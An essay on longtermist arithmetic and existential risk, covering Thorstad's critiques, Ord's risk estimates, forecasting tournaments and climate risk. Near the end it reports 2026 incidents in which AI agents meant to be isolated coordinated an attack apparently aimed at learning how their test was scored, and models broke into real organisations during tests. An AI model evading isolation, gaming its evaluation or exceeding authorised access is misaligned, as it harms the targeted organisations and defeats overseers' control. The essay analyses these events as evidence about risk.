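Analysts would do better to describe each outcome in plain terms and estimate its probability separately. They could give one figure for extinction, another for a permanent return to subsistence farming, and another for a world government that nobody can remove for five hundred years. Readers could then decide how bad each would be. Somebody would still have to choose which outcomes to include, but a critic could see what was missing and ask for it.

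If worldwide surveillance would reduce the chance of extinction by one percentage point but increase the chance of a lasting tyranny by two, a minister can't decide whether to accept it without judging how much worse extinction is than tyranny. Cremer and Kemp agree that we need some existential ethics to tell whether a remedy is proportionate to the danger.

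## Whether the size of the future justifies the priority

How much worse extinction is than tyranny, or than anything else, depends partly on how much future there is to lose. Bostrom estimated that the future could hold at least 10¹⁶ lives even if nobody leaves the Earth, and multiplied that number by a small reduction in risk. Much of the criticism of this method comes from inside Oxford. David Thorstad wrote two of the most detailed objections while at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, and later edited *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), a collection of work by supporters and critics, with Greaves and Barrett. He thinks the calculations go wrong even if we accept total utilitarianism and expected value.

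### One century at a time

In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad (2023) argues that the more dangerous our situation is, the less we may gain by reducing the danger. He begins with a simple model from Ord, in which every century humanity survives has the same value, *v*, the risk of extinction, *r*, is the same in every century, and nothing valuable happens after extinction.

We get *v* from this century if we survive it, which has a probability of 1 − r. We get *v* from the next century if we survive both, which has a probability of (1 − r)², and so on. The expected value of the future is therefore

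v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

The future is worth 5v, or five centuries like this one, if the risk is 1/6 per century, and 999v if the risk is 1/1000.

Now suppose we reduce this century's risk by a fraction *f* and leave later centuries as they were. Our chance of surviving the century rises by fr. Surviving it is worth *v* for the century itself plus v(1 − r)/r for everything afterwards, which adds up to v/r. So the gain is

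fr × v/r = fv.

The gain from halving this century's risk is the same whether the risk is high or low. If the risk is 1/6, halving it adds 1/12 to our chance of reaching a future worth 6*v*, a gain of half the value of one century. If the risk is 1/1000, halving it adds only 1/2000, but to our chance of reaching a future worth 1,000*v*, so the gain is the same. Even eliminating this century's risk gains only *v*.

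High risk weakens the case if we measure reductions in percentage points. Taking 0.05 points off a risk of 1/1000 gains 0.5v, but taking the same amount off a risk of 1/6 gains only 0.003v. Thorstad compares two people who each face a 20 per cent chance of dying every day, one for a weekend and the other for a year. The first should do a great deal to survive the weekend. The second will almost certainly die within the year, so she would do better to enjoy the days she has.

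More generous assumptions add little to the value of reducing risk while the risk stays high. If the value of a century grows with the square of its number, the tenth is worth a hundred times as much as the first. Reducing this century's risk by a tenth then gains nearly 50,000*v* if the risk is 0.2 per cent, but only 4.5*v* if it is 20 per cent. If every century is instead worth the same *v*, reducing a 20 per cent risk by a tenth in every century gains five ninths of *v*.

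But *v* is still large. If a century contains ten billion lives, reducing total existential risk by one per cent of its present level would be worth 100 million lives. At a cost of $250 billion, that would be $2,500 a life, less than the roughly $4,000 that Greaves and MacAskill give for saving a life with bednets. On this model, reducing existential risk can be a good cause, but it cannot be astronomically better than the others.

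### The time of perils

The obvious reply is that the risk will fall. Carl Sagan thought a civilisation with powerful new technology goes through a dangerous period and then, if it survives, learns to live safely. Ord assumes something similar in his plan for reaching existential security. Thorstad calls this the *time of perils* hypothesis and agrees it could restore the astronomical numbers.

Suppose the risk is 1/6 this century and one in a million in every later century. If we survive this century, we can expect about a million more. Reducing this century's risk by a tenth adds 1/60 to our chance of survival and gains about 16,700v, compared with 0.1v in the simple model. Here, a higher present risk strengthens the case, because cutting it by a tenth adds more to our chance of survival.

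The dangerous period has to be short, however, and the later risk has to be very low. *High risk, low reward* gives the value of reducing this century's risk by a tenth when the risk is 20 per cent for as long as the dangerous period lasts:

| Later risk per century | 2 dangerous centuries | 10 dangerous centuries | 50 dangerous centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 2.8v | 0.1v |
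| 0.01% | 160v | 26.9v | 0.1v |

If the dangerous period lasted fifty centuries, humanity would have about a 1 in 70,000 chance of reaching safety, so it would hardly matter how good a safe future would be.

Anyone who thinks the risk is high because technology has become so destructive might expect it to rise as technology improves. Sagan and Ord hope it will fall instead as humanity becomes wiser. Thorstad answers that the improvements we can foresee are too small, because the risk has to fall soon and by a factor of thousands. If a country with a twentieth of the world's people began to care equally about everyone, it would have at most twenty times as much reason to prevent a catastrophe.

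Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that as people get richer, they should spend a growing share of their income on safety, because extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose. In his model, this spending can eventually drive the risk towards zero. Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments available, but he points out that consumption causes the risk in the model, whereas most people who worry about extinction worry about technology. The model also assumes that society divides its resources in the best way, but in practice each country would prefer the others to pay for safety.

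Settling other planets would protect us from asteroids and volcanoes, which are unlikely to devastate two planets at once. But on Ord's estimates, removing every natural risk would leave more than 99.9 per cent of this century's existential risk. A hostile AI able to take over the Earth could probably reach Mars too, as could an engineered virus carried by ship. Colonies many light years apart would be safer, as the astronomer Milan Ćirković argues, but we are thousands of years from founding them, and the dangerous period has to end long before then.

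Thorstad sets aside the argument that may matter most to the Oxford school, that superintelligent AI could end the dangerous period. Bostrom suggested in 2014 that a single power with such a system might manage all the other risks. This at least explains why the risk could be high now and low soon afterwards, since the most dangerous invention would also be the remedy. But the system would have to be safe itself, and then stop everyone, for a million centuries, from doing anything that could destroy civilisation. A power able to do that could also make a tyranny permanent. AI might instead help in more modest ways, such as designing vaccines, but it would also help people design diseases.

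None of these arguments is strong enough to make the hypothesis probable, but it doesn't have to be. If we give a one per cent chance to the future in which the risk falls to one in a million, reducing this century's risk by a tenth has an expected value of at least 167v. Thorstad has good grounds for doubting the time of perils, but to bring that value down to the 0.1v of the simple model, he would have to give the hypothesis less than one chance in 160,000. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who thinks it would be overconfident to give a very high *or* a very low probability to our surviving for a billion years.

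### Correcting the published estimates

Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, first examines Bostrom's claim that reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth 10⁸ lives even if we never left the Earth. The calculation works only if the reduction applies to the *total* risk over the next billion years, or ten million centuries. For humanity to have even one chance in 10⁸ of surviving that long, the risk must average less than two in a million per century. If it is now 1/6, we would have to make it about 90,000 times smaller and keep it there. Someone who believes in the time of perils can defend Bostrom, because nearly all of the total risk would then fall in the present century. This disagreement therefore depends, like the previous one, on whether there is a time of perils.

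Thorstad's next correction adds something new. In 2017 Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie considered a $250 billion programme that would reduce the risk of extinction from a biological catastrophe by one per cent. In one of their models that risk is between 1 in 20,000 and about 1 in 7,000 a century. They assumed that ten billion people would otherwise live on Earth for a million years, and arrived at a cost of $18 to $50 for each year of life saved. But they left out every other danger that could kill those people in the meantime. Thorstad recalculates the cost with a total risk of 20 per cent a century and a programme that works only in this century. For the lower figure of 1 in 20,000:

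- The programme reduces the chance of extinction by one per cent of 1 in 20,000, which is 1 in 2 million.
- Surviving the century is worth v/r, or five centuries of ten billion people, which is 5 × 10¹² years of life.
- The gain is 5 × 10¹² ÷ 2 million = 2.5 million years of life.
- At $250 billion, each year of life costs $100,000, where the original estimate was $50.

With the higher biological risk, the cost is about $35,000. Thorstad's benchmark for the best global health charities is $100, so the programme has gone from better than malaria prevention to hundreds of times worse. If the total risk is only one per cent a century, the cost is $1,800 to $5,000, still far above the benchmark.

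The same correction weakens Greaves and MacAskill's AI example less. They assume that $1 billion would reduce the risk by 1 in 100,000. If the total risk is 1/6 a century, humanity can expect to survive for six more centuries, which would contain 60 billion lives. The money would then save an expected 600,000 lives at about $1,700 each. That is still cheaper than saving lives with bednets, though it depends on the same guess about what $1 billion would achieve.

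We also don't know the total risk, and averaging over our uncertainty favours the longtermist. *Extinction risk and longtermism* mentions the economist Nicholas Stern's figure of 0.1 per cent a year, which Yew-Kwang Ng thinks is at least ten times too high. At Stern's rate humanity would last about 1,000 years on average, and at a tenth of that rate about 10,000. If we find the two equally credible, we should expect humanity to last 5,500 years. A constant risk of 0.018 per cent a year would give the same result, which is much nearer to Ng's figure than to Stern's.

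Thorstad's last correction is to the number of future births, which Bostrom and MacAskill estimate from how many people the Earth could support. Most demographers expect the population to peak by 2100 and then shrink. Thorstad cites a projection by Michael Geruso and Dean Spears that at most 20 to 30 billion more people will be born if women go on to have 1.66 children on average. If we replace Greaves and MacAskill's most restricted estimate, 10¹⁴ people, with 30 billion, their AI project saves 0.03 lives per $100, about the same as the 0.025 saved by bednets.

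Nobody can predict birth rates for a million years, and even a one per cent chance that the restricted estimate is right would put the AI project well ahead again. But larger estimates of the future population depend more on a change in how people come into existence. Thorstad observes that digital minds designed to spread would be much more likely than human families to fill the available space. So the largest estimates depend on the kind of future that Cremer and Kemp call techno-utopian.

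Gustav Alexandrie and Maya Eden use population models to question whether extinction is special. They describe their work in *Summary thread*, a forum page where contributors to the 2025 collection explained their chapters. If a catastrophe kills a tenth of humanity and the population stays a tenth smaller forever, a tenth of all future lives are lost too, which is as many per death as in extinction. Extinction is worse per death only if the population would partly recover from the smaller disaster. Europe's population recovered after the Black Death, but at the time the food supply largely determined how many children survived. Of their three models, only the one based on that relationship clearly predicts recovery from a pandemic. None of the three predicts recovery from a disaster that destroys people, buildings and natural resources in equal proportion. So even someone who cares mainly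 about the far future may have as much reason to prevent famines and wars as to prevent extinction.

### Very small chances of very large benefits

In a thought experiment called Pascal's mugging, a stranger asks the director of a charity for $4,000, enough to save a life with bednets. He promises to use magic to save 10²⁰ people in return. The director thinks there is one chance in 10¹⁵ that he is telling the truth, so the expected value of paying him is 100,000 lives. If she lowers her estimate to one in 10²⁵, he can raise his promise to 10³⁰ people. Philosophers call the view that any certain benefit, however large, is worse than some tiny chance of a sufficiently enormous one *fanaticism*. Bostrom's suggestion that reducing risk by 10⁻²⁰ might be worth more than a billion lives looks like an example.

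Beckstead and Teruji Thomas use a series of choices to show why it is hard to avoid fanaticism without giving up something else that seems obvious. Most of us would prefer a 99 per cent chance of saving 10,000 people to saving 1,000 for certain. We would also accept a chance 99 per cent as large as that one to save ten times as many people. After 2,000 such steps, the chance of saving anyone is less than one in 500 million. Anyone who accepts every step, and who thinks that if A is better than B and B is better than C then A is better than C, must prefer that tiny chance to saving the 1,000 for certain. Anyone who refuses must either reject that principle or hold that, at some step, a slightly smaller chance isn't worth taking however many more people it would save.

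Another way to avoid the problem is to ignore all chances below, say, one in a million. But then a donor would turn down a project that reduces the risk of extinction by one in ten million, and 100,000 donors following the same rule would together turn down a reduction of one percentage point. We could instead say that each additional life adds less value as the total value approaches some upper limit. In that case, the value of saving a thousand people today would depend on how many people were happy in ancient Egypt, which seems irrelevant.

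Longtermists can also reply that the chances they care about are not tiny. Ord puts existential risk this century at one in six. But the relevant chance is that our action makes the difference. In Greaves and MacAskill's example, finding the remaining asteroids reduces the risk of extinction by about 1 in 300 billion, which looks like Pascal's mugging. In their AI safety example, spending a billion dollars reduces it by 1 in 100,000, and people fasten their seat belts against smaller chances than that. Schmidt and Barrett (2023), in *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, argue that the case for longtermism may be more robust for institutions than for individuals. One reason may be that a government can change the risk by more than a negligible amount.

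This reply only half succeeds, because an astronomical benefit also requires an astronomically large future, which is itself uncertain. Once we include the 0.01 per cent chance that humans settle the Milky Way, the chance that the AI money makes the difference to whether the galaxy is settled is one in a billion. Someone who refuses to act on chances that small can still support the project, but must justify it by the value of smaller, more likely futures.

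### Whether we can know what our actions will do

Even a good chance of changing the future is no use if we can't tell whether we would make it better. Helping someone across the road could lead to the birth of a dictator, but it could just as easily prevent one, so these possibilities cancel out in our calculations. It is harder to decide when we have reasons on both sides and no way to weigh them. Bednets save children, but they may also change the size of later populations, and so affect economic growth, wars and the climate. Any of these effects could be larger than the original benefit, and we don't know which of them are good. Greaves and others call this problem *cluelessness*.

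Many longtermists hope that preventing extinction is an exception. Extinction is permanent, so preventing it can have effects that don't fade with time. We can also identify some of its causes today. We don't need to know what later generations will do, as long as we are reasonably confident that the future will be good on balance.

People disagree about whether the size of the future justifies giving priority to existential risk. In *Summary thread*, Heather Browning and Walter Veit say that humans kill more animals each year than there have ever been humans, and that many of these animals suffer a good deal. A long human future might therefore contain far more suffering than happiness, unless people come to treat animals better.

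We also need to know that a project will reduce the risk. According to Thorstad, Ord himself opposes research on deflecting asteroids, because the same technology could direct one towards the Earth. Unintended effects also may not cancel out. *On the Prospects of Longtermism*, an Oxford paper that criticises MacAskill's optimism, argues that harming is easier than benefiting, so unintended effects will tend to be bad.

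In the 2025 version of their essay, Greaves and MacAskill imagine a longtermist in the Middle Ages. She might have tried to spread Christianity by force, since it would not have occurred to her that science could transform the world. They argue that we can only ask what it is reasonable to do given what we know, and that failing to think of a possibility is like lacking any other information. That may excuse her, but it doesn't give us much confidence in her plan. Thorstad thinks his corrections should lower our confidence too. If earlier estimates left out three things that change the answer by factors of hundreds or thousands, they have probably left out others.

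The exception seems sound for finding asteroids, since a telescope is unlikely to do much harm. It is much weaker for AI, where research meant to make systems safer can also make them more capable, and the longtermist arithmetic relies on AI more than on any other example.

### People who may never exist

The arithmetic also assumes that creating happy people is good. People with a *person-affecting view* deny this because they think one outcome can be better than another only if it is better for somebody.

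One attraction of this view is that it avoids what Parfit called the "repugnant conclusion". Total utilitarians must prefer a trillion people whose lives are barely worth living, with a well-being of 0.1 each, to ten billion people with a well-being of 8 each.

But person-affecting views also have difficulties. Suppose a couple could have no child, or have a child whose well-being would be either 5 or 8. If having the child is exactly as good as not having one, then having her at 5 and having her at 8 are each exactly as good as having no child, and so as good as each other. Yet 8 is clearly better for her than 5. Defenders usually reply that having a child and not having one can't be precisely compared.

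Most people also think it is bad to create a miserable person, even if it isn't good to create a happy one. If we apply this to a future with a trillion happy people and a thousand miserable ones, only the thousand count, so a painless extinction would be an improvement, which hardly anyone believes. We could let the happy lives offset the miserable ones but add no value beyond that, but then we would be counting the happy lives after all.

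Nobody has a theory of population ethics that avoids every unwelcome result. Someone unsure which theory is right might give total utilitarianism a ten per cent chance and still act on it, because so much more is at stake if it is true. This reasoning is risky because people could then justify acting on any theory by claiming that more is at stake if it is true.

### What people alive today have at stake

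We can avoid most of these problems by considering only people who already exist. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, a chapter of the 2025 collection, Shulman and Thornley begin with Ord's estimates for the next hundred years: 10 per cent for an existential catastrophe from AI, 3 per cent for one from an engineered pandemic and 5 per cent for a full-scale nuclear war. If the three are independent, the chance of at least one is about 17 per cent over the century, or 1.85 per cent a decade. They assume each would kill at least five billion of the world's nine billion people, so an American's chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years is at least 5/9 × 1.85%, or about one per cent. They say this is roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

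American government agencies commonly value the prevention of one expected death at around $10 million. If a programme reduced the risk of dying in an existential catastrophe from 1 per cent to 0.9 per cent for each of 340 million Americans, it would prevent about 340,000 expected deaths, which would be worth $3.4 trillion. If Ord's estimates are ten times too high, reducing the risk by the same proportion would still be worth $340 billion. This argument requires no assumptions about the distant future, though it does require evidence that some programme could reduce the risk by a tenth.

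This argument gets stronger as present risk rises, whereas in Thorstad's models high risk can weaken the case from future generations. He accepts that the benefits to living people alone may make some projects worthwhile.

Shulman and Thornley think the longtermist argument "overshoots" because a government that followed it would impose extreme sacrifices on its citizens for tiny reductions in risk. They claim that policies based on ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much, and that voters could accept them.

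Several of the Oxford school's conclusions don't depend on an astronomical number of future people. Governments should probably spend much more on preventing pandemics and nuclear war even if future generations don't count. Parfit's judgement about the two wars requires counting them, but a modest number is enough. A war that killed 99 per cent of today's population would kill 7.9 billion people. If humanity then recovered and 30 billion more people lived, extinction would instead have meant the loss of 38 billion lives, nearly five times as many.

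Bostrom's stronger claims do depend on the large numbers. Reducing risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of ten million years only if civilisation is likely to last for an extremely long time afterwards, which requires the risk to fall almost to zero and stay there. The claim that the smallest reduction in risk is worth more than a billion lives depends on the same condition.

A refuge for ten thousand people would do almost nothing for the other eight billion of us, so a cost-benefit analysis based on our own safety would not justify its cost. Shulman and Thornley think governments should build refuges anyway, to the extent that citizens are willing to pay for humanity to continue even if they themselves do not survive.

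## Whether risks can be studied one hazard at a time

Shulman and Thornley's calculation treats AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war as independent dangers. They took the probabilities from *The Precipice*, in which Ord estimates the risk from each threat to humanity separately. Researchers who take a systems approach object that a war can start a pandemic and a famine can start a war, so separate estimates may leave out much of the danger. Ord's own view is closer to theirs than his estimates suggest.

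### Ord's list

Ord's numbers are his best guesses at the chance that each danger will cause an existential catastrophe within a hundred years. He discusses most of them in a podcast interview (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris's *#72*, 2020). The forum post *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* gives the rest.

| Danger | Chance in the next hundred years |
|---|---|
| Unaligned AI (AI with goals that conflict with ours) | 1 in 10 |
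| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen human-caused dangers | 1 in 30 |
| Other human-caused dangers, such as dystopias and nanotechnology | 1 in 50 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Environmental damage of other kinds | 1 in 1,000 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Supervolcanoes | 1 in 10,000 |
| Asteroids and comets | 1 in a million |
| Exploding stars | 1 in a billion |
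| All of them together | about 1 in 6 |

The first four rows account for about 98 per cent of the risk and have the least evidence behind them. One of them covers dangers that nobody has thought of yet.

Ord estimates the risk from natural dangers by looking at how long we have survived. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 2,000 centuries. If the natural risk of extinction had been 1 per cent a century, the chance of lasting this long would have been 0.99²⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 500 million. The risk must therefore have been much lower, and Ord thinks the record supports a figure below 1 in 2,000 a century. This argument even covers natural dangers we haven't discovered. But Cremer and Kemp point out that it assumes people are as vulnerable today as they were in the Palaeolithic. Ord admits that this is doubtful for pandemics, because we travel far more than our ancestors did, though we also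 know about germs.

There is no such record for new technology. Ord gets his figure for AI by multiplying two guesses, a 50 per cent chance that we will create something more intelligent than humanity this century and a 20 per cent chance that we will lose control of our future if we do. He estimates that engineered pandemics are over three hundred times as dangerous as natural ones, mainly because somebody might design a disease to kill everyone, whereas natural selection favours diseases that spread, whether or not they kill.

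Ord's total of 1 in 6 already allows for our attempts to avoid catastrophe. He told Wiblin and colleagues that he would put the total at about 1 in 3 if we went on mostly ignoring these dangers. He expects near misses to frighten governments into acting.

Ord says that each estimate could easily be three times too high or too low, which *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* finds surprisingly confident for such a subject. If we change only the figure for AI and treat the dangers as independent, the total risk falls to about 12 per cent if the AI risk is a third of Ord's estimate, and rises to about 36 per cent if it is three times his estimate. The post also complains that Ord never says exactly what "unaligned AI" covers. It might mean only systems that try to seize power, or also include obedient systems in the hands of a dictator and a gradual transfer of decisions to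 machines.

### What other forecasters think

*Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a tournament that ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants included 89 superforecasters, who had done unusually well at predicting things like elections and economic events. The other 80 were specialists, many of them in AI, biology, nuclear weapons or existential risk. All the participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them with others in their own group, and finally joined mixed teams whose members tried to persuade one another.

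| | Ord: existential catastrophe in a hundred years | Specialists: extinction by 2100 | Superforecasters: extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 10% | 3% | 0.38% |
| Engineered pandemics | 3.3% | 1% | 0.01% |
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 0.55% | 0.074% |
| All causes | 17% | 6% | 1% |

The tournament's figures are medians. They should be lower than Ord's, because he includes collapses and dystopias that leave survivors, while the tournament counted only disasters that left fewer than 5,000 people alive. Yet the specialists' estimate for extinction by nuclear war is more than five times Ord's estimate for any existential catastrophe from nuclear war. AI is the largest risk in all three columns, but the estimates for it differ by a factor of up to 26.

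Superforecasters and specialists read each other's reasons and argued for months, but hardly anyone changed their mind, and the superforecasters' estimates remained lower than the specialists'. The superforecasters' median estimates for the three named dangers add up to less than half of their median for all causes. Medians don't have to add up, but the difference may mean that the superforecasters expected much of the danger to come from something the organisers hadn't listed separately, or from several things at once.

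We can now check some of the participants' short-term predictions. The superforecasters gave an AI system about a 2 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists gave it about 9 per cent. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute found in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) that both groups had underestimated progress in AI, but neither was clearly more accurate overall. So their short-term record gives us little reason to prefer either group's view of extinction risk.

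Later surveys have not settled the matter. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace and colleagues (2024) asked 2,778 AI researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The median answer was 5 per cent when the question was about future advances in AI, and 10 per cent when it was about our inability to control advanced systems. The second outcome is a special case of the first, so it can't be more likely. We shouldn't read much into the difference between 5 and 10 per cent when a question's wording can double the answer.

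*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a 2026 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, in which the median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence existed. That isn't quite the event in the first of Ord's two guesses about AI, but if we replace his 50 per cent with 80 and keep his 20 per cent chance of losing control, the risk from AI rises from 10 to 16 per cent.

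### What Ord changed

In *The Precipice Revisited*, a February 2024 talk, Ord reassessed four of the dangers. He thought the risk from climate change had fallen and the risk from nuclear war had risen, while for pandemics and AI some changes had raised the risk and others had lowered it. He gave no new numbers, because he had rounded most of the old ones to the nearest factor of ten and none had changed that much.

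Ord's reasons for the nuclear change were mostly political. Russia had invaded Ukraine, the last major arms treaty between Russia and the United States was due to expire in February 2026, and the MacArthur Foundation, which had provided about 45 per cent of the funding for work on nuclear peace, had stopped funding it. He still knew of no scientifically established way for a war with existing arsenals to kill everyone. The arrangements for preventing nuclear war had got worse while the weapons stayed much the same, and systems researchers study this kind of change.

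Ord had expected humanity to unite against an obvious common danger, but during COVID-19 it did so for only a few months before dividing along the usual national and political lines. Scientists produced several vaccines within a year, when experts had expected to wait at least two, but Britain and the United States spent disappointingly little on preparing for the next pandemic. The political response matters for the other risks on Ord's list too, because he had halved his estimate of the total risk from 1 in 3 to 1 in 6 partly because he thought frightening events would wake people up. COVID-19 was very frightening, yet by his own account governments did not even panic afterwards.

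### Risk factors

Ord's list has a row for nuclear war but none for the hostility between countries that might lead to one. He calls such things *risk factors*, meaning anything that raises the chance of an existential catastrophe, whether or not it could cause one by itself. (The opposite, according to the wiki entry *existential risk factor*, is a security factor.) To measure a risk factor, he asks how much safer we would be without it:

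contribution of the factor = total risk as things stand − total risk without the factor.

Ord thinks that if we could be certain of avoiding great-power war for the next century, total risk would fall by about a tenth. Since he puts total risk at 1 in 6, that is a fall of about 1.7 percentage points. This is seventeen times the risk he assigns to nuclear war, so great-power war must add to total risk mostly in other ways. Countries that fear each other build more weapons and are less able to cooperate over AI or disease. *Modelling Great Power conflict as an existential risk factor*, another forum post, also treats such conflict as something that affects several existential risks at once.

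Cremer and Kemp call it naive to ask whether something "is" an existential risk. They would rather ask how much it would increase the likelihood of human extinction, given the state of the world. Ord uses the same question to define a risk factor, except that he asks about existential catastrophe rather than extinction alone.

Critics still object to Ord's distinction between direct risks and risk factors, and to the priority he gives direct risks. Cremer and Kemp doubt that anyone understands society well enough to make the distinction. Deogin (2022), in *Beyond Simple Existential Risk*, a talk to effective altruists, makes fun of it by imagining a nuclear war that kills everyone except one man, who then trips over a rock and falls off a cliff, and asking whether the war or the rock was the direct risk. Deogin admits that this is absurd and offers a better case, in which a deadly disease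 spreads through international trade, governments respond by cutting transport, and the cuts combine with a changing climate to cause famines that neither would have caused alone.

Ord has a practical reason for keeping the distinction. Almost everything people already value, such as good schools, probably makes humanity a little safer. He worries that people who learn about risk factors will decide that the work they already wanted to do helps prevent extinction, leaving nobody to do the neglected work on particular dangers. That worry is a reason to require anyone who says that better schools reduce existential risk to estimate by how much, as Ord does for war, but it doesn't justify ignoring risk factors.

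### Climate change

Ord had expected to show fairly easily that climate change was hardly an existential risk, but found this harder to do. He told Wiblin and colleagues that one paper in *Nature* rules out a runaway greenhouse effect, in which the oceans would evaporate and leave the Earth like Venus. Scientists were less sure about a "moist" greenhouse effect, which might add about 40°C.

In *Climate Endgame* (2022), Kemp and ten colleagues argued that scientists had paid too little attention to the worst outcomes, especially warming above 3°C, given how likely such warming was. They proposed research on how climate change could lead to famine, extreme weather, war and disease, and how these might together bring down societies. They did not claim that extinction was likely, and they gave no probability for it.

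In the same year, John Halstead wrote a long report, *Climate Change and Longtermism*, for donors deciding which risks to address. He tried several ways of estimating the chance that climate change would directly cause extinction, and struggled to get above 1 in 100,000. He also considered indirect routes, such as war between great powers, and thought these risks were small.

Halstead and Kemp's team could both be right about much of this. A chance of several per cent that hundreds of millions of people will starve is an excellent reason for scientists to study extreme warming, even if the chance that everybody will die is extremely small. Halstead was advising donors who want to know whether climate change could end humanity, while Kemp and his colleagues were telling scientists which outcomes they had neglected.

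They do disagree about chains of several steps. Deogin, a critic who also calls Halstead a meticulous scholar, recalls raising cascading risks with him and being told they weren't worth investigating. Ord has a similar doubt about what he calls double catastrophes. If two disasters are independent and each has a 1 in 100 chance, the chance of both is only 1 in 10,000. Ord also considers a 1 in 20 chance of extreme warming that would make a natural pandemic ten times as dangerous. Given his estimate of 1 in 10,000 for the risk from natural pandemics, this adds only about 1 in 22,000 to total risk.

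But Ord also mentions another route. Even moderate warming may take up so much of governments' attention and goodwill that it raises the largest risks, such as those from AI and engineered pandemics, by something like a tenth. On his list those two add up to about 13.3 per cent. If climate change has already raised that figure by a tenth, it accounts for about 1.2 percentage points of it, which is twelve times the figure for climate change on his list and slightly more than the 0.1 to 1 per cent he guessed for climate change as a risk factor. The tenth is only a guess, but the example shows that a modest effect on a large risk can matter much more than a dramatic effect on a small one.

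The good news in Ord's 2024 talk applies less to this indirect risk than to the direct one. Emissions are now well below the worst path scientists used in their projections. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change also estimates a 95 per cent chance that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet by less than 5°C. Both findings make extreme warming less likely, but the strain on governments comes from the warming we expect.

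Ord and Kemp also agree that extreme warming needs more research. In 2020 Ord called for substantially more of it, including a search for mechanisms that nobody has thought of, and *Climate Endgame* called for nearly the same thing two years later.

### Is AI first because it is speculative?

Cremer and Kemp think that the usual method favours dangers we know little about. Scientists have plenty of data on climate change, so they can often show that a proposed route to extinction wouldn't work, but nobody can do this for a machine that doesn't exist. Anyone who looks for the one hazard that could kill everybody, they say, "will end up writing science fiction". They quote Ord's admission that the case for AI risk is the most speculative of those for the major risks in his book. They also doubt the value of the survey of AI researchers that, they say, his estimate relies on.

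The critics have a point about the method, because an estimate of a risk can stay high, as well as low, when little is known about it. But a speculative danger can turn out to be real. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi told colleagues that a nuclear chain reaction was a "remote possibility", and within four years he was in charge of the first reactor. On the other hand, Bostrom ranked the misuse of self-replicating nanotechnology as the first danger in 2002, and few people would put it first now.

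In 2026 AI developers began to report incidents of a kind that had been hypothetical five years earlier. The most serious was the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. METR, which evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The attack seems to have been aimed mainly at finding out how the agents' test was scored. In the same month, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests.

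An argument that AI could destroy humanity's future needs at least four steps: someone builds systems that can act effectively in the real world, the systems do things nobody authorised, people are unable to stop them, and the result is permanent. The incidents are strong evidence that the first two steps can happen, at least on computer networks, so critics can no longer call the whole argument speculation.

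The evidence on the third step is mixed. OpenAI contained its agents, but it didn't discover until 20 July that they had probably carried out an attack that began on 11 July. The incidents are almost no evidence about the fourth step, because breaking into a company to understand a test falls far short of killing eight billion people or ruling them forever. They are some reason to raise the 20 per cent chance of losing control in Ord's calculation, but we can't tell from them by how much.

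Systems researchers can also learn from what happened. Faulty tests and inadequate isolation let the agents reach real organisations, so the way people ran the laboratories was partly to blame, just as Japan's supervision of its nuclear industry was partly to blame for Fukushima. A researcher who studied only how clever the agents were would miss this.

### Decisive and accumulative risk

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, tries to accommodate both approaches. In a *decisive* catastrophe, a superintelligent system causes extinction or an unrecoverable decline through an abrupt, large-scale event. In an *accumulative* one, many smaller disruptions, caused by many different AI systems, gradually weaken society until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse.

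Her example of the second kind is set in 2040. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made public debate nearly impossible. Machines have taken almost 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, governments watch everyone, and criminals can break into household devices. People might cope with any one of these. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents, markets crash, and nobody trusts the authorities enough to follow their instructions. Riots grow into regional wars and then larger ones, and civilisation collapses.

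Kasirzadeh quotes Ord as saying that by catastrophe he means "a single decisive event rather than any combination of events". This may not exclude her second type, because Ord also told Wiblin and colleagues that an existential catastrophe happens when we lose our potential, not when people die. For an asteroid, that could be the last day to launch a mission to deflect it. A slow collapse could have such a day too, although nobody would notice it at the time.

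When the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023, he said his worries were different from Timnit Gebru's, which he did not consider existentially serious. On Kasirzadeh's account, the harms Gebru studies could be early steps towards the disaster Hinton fears, though not every social harm leads to it.

The weakest part of the 2040 story is its ending, in which civilisation collapses permanently. Past civilisations have collapsed and people have built new ones. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is much more closely connected, and gives COVID-19 as an example. The pandemic showed how fast trouble can spread, but the world also recovered from it. A long chain of events is also less probable than any of its links, and Wiblin suspects that vivid detail makes people forget this. Kasirzadeh could answer that her argument doesn't rely on this particular chain, because many others could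 lead to the same result. How much that helps depends on how many there are and how likely each one is, and she gives no probabilities.

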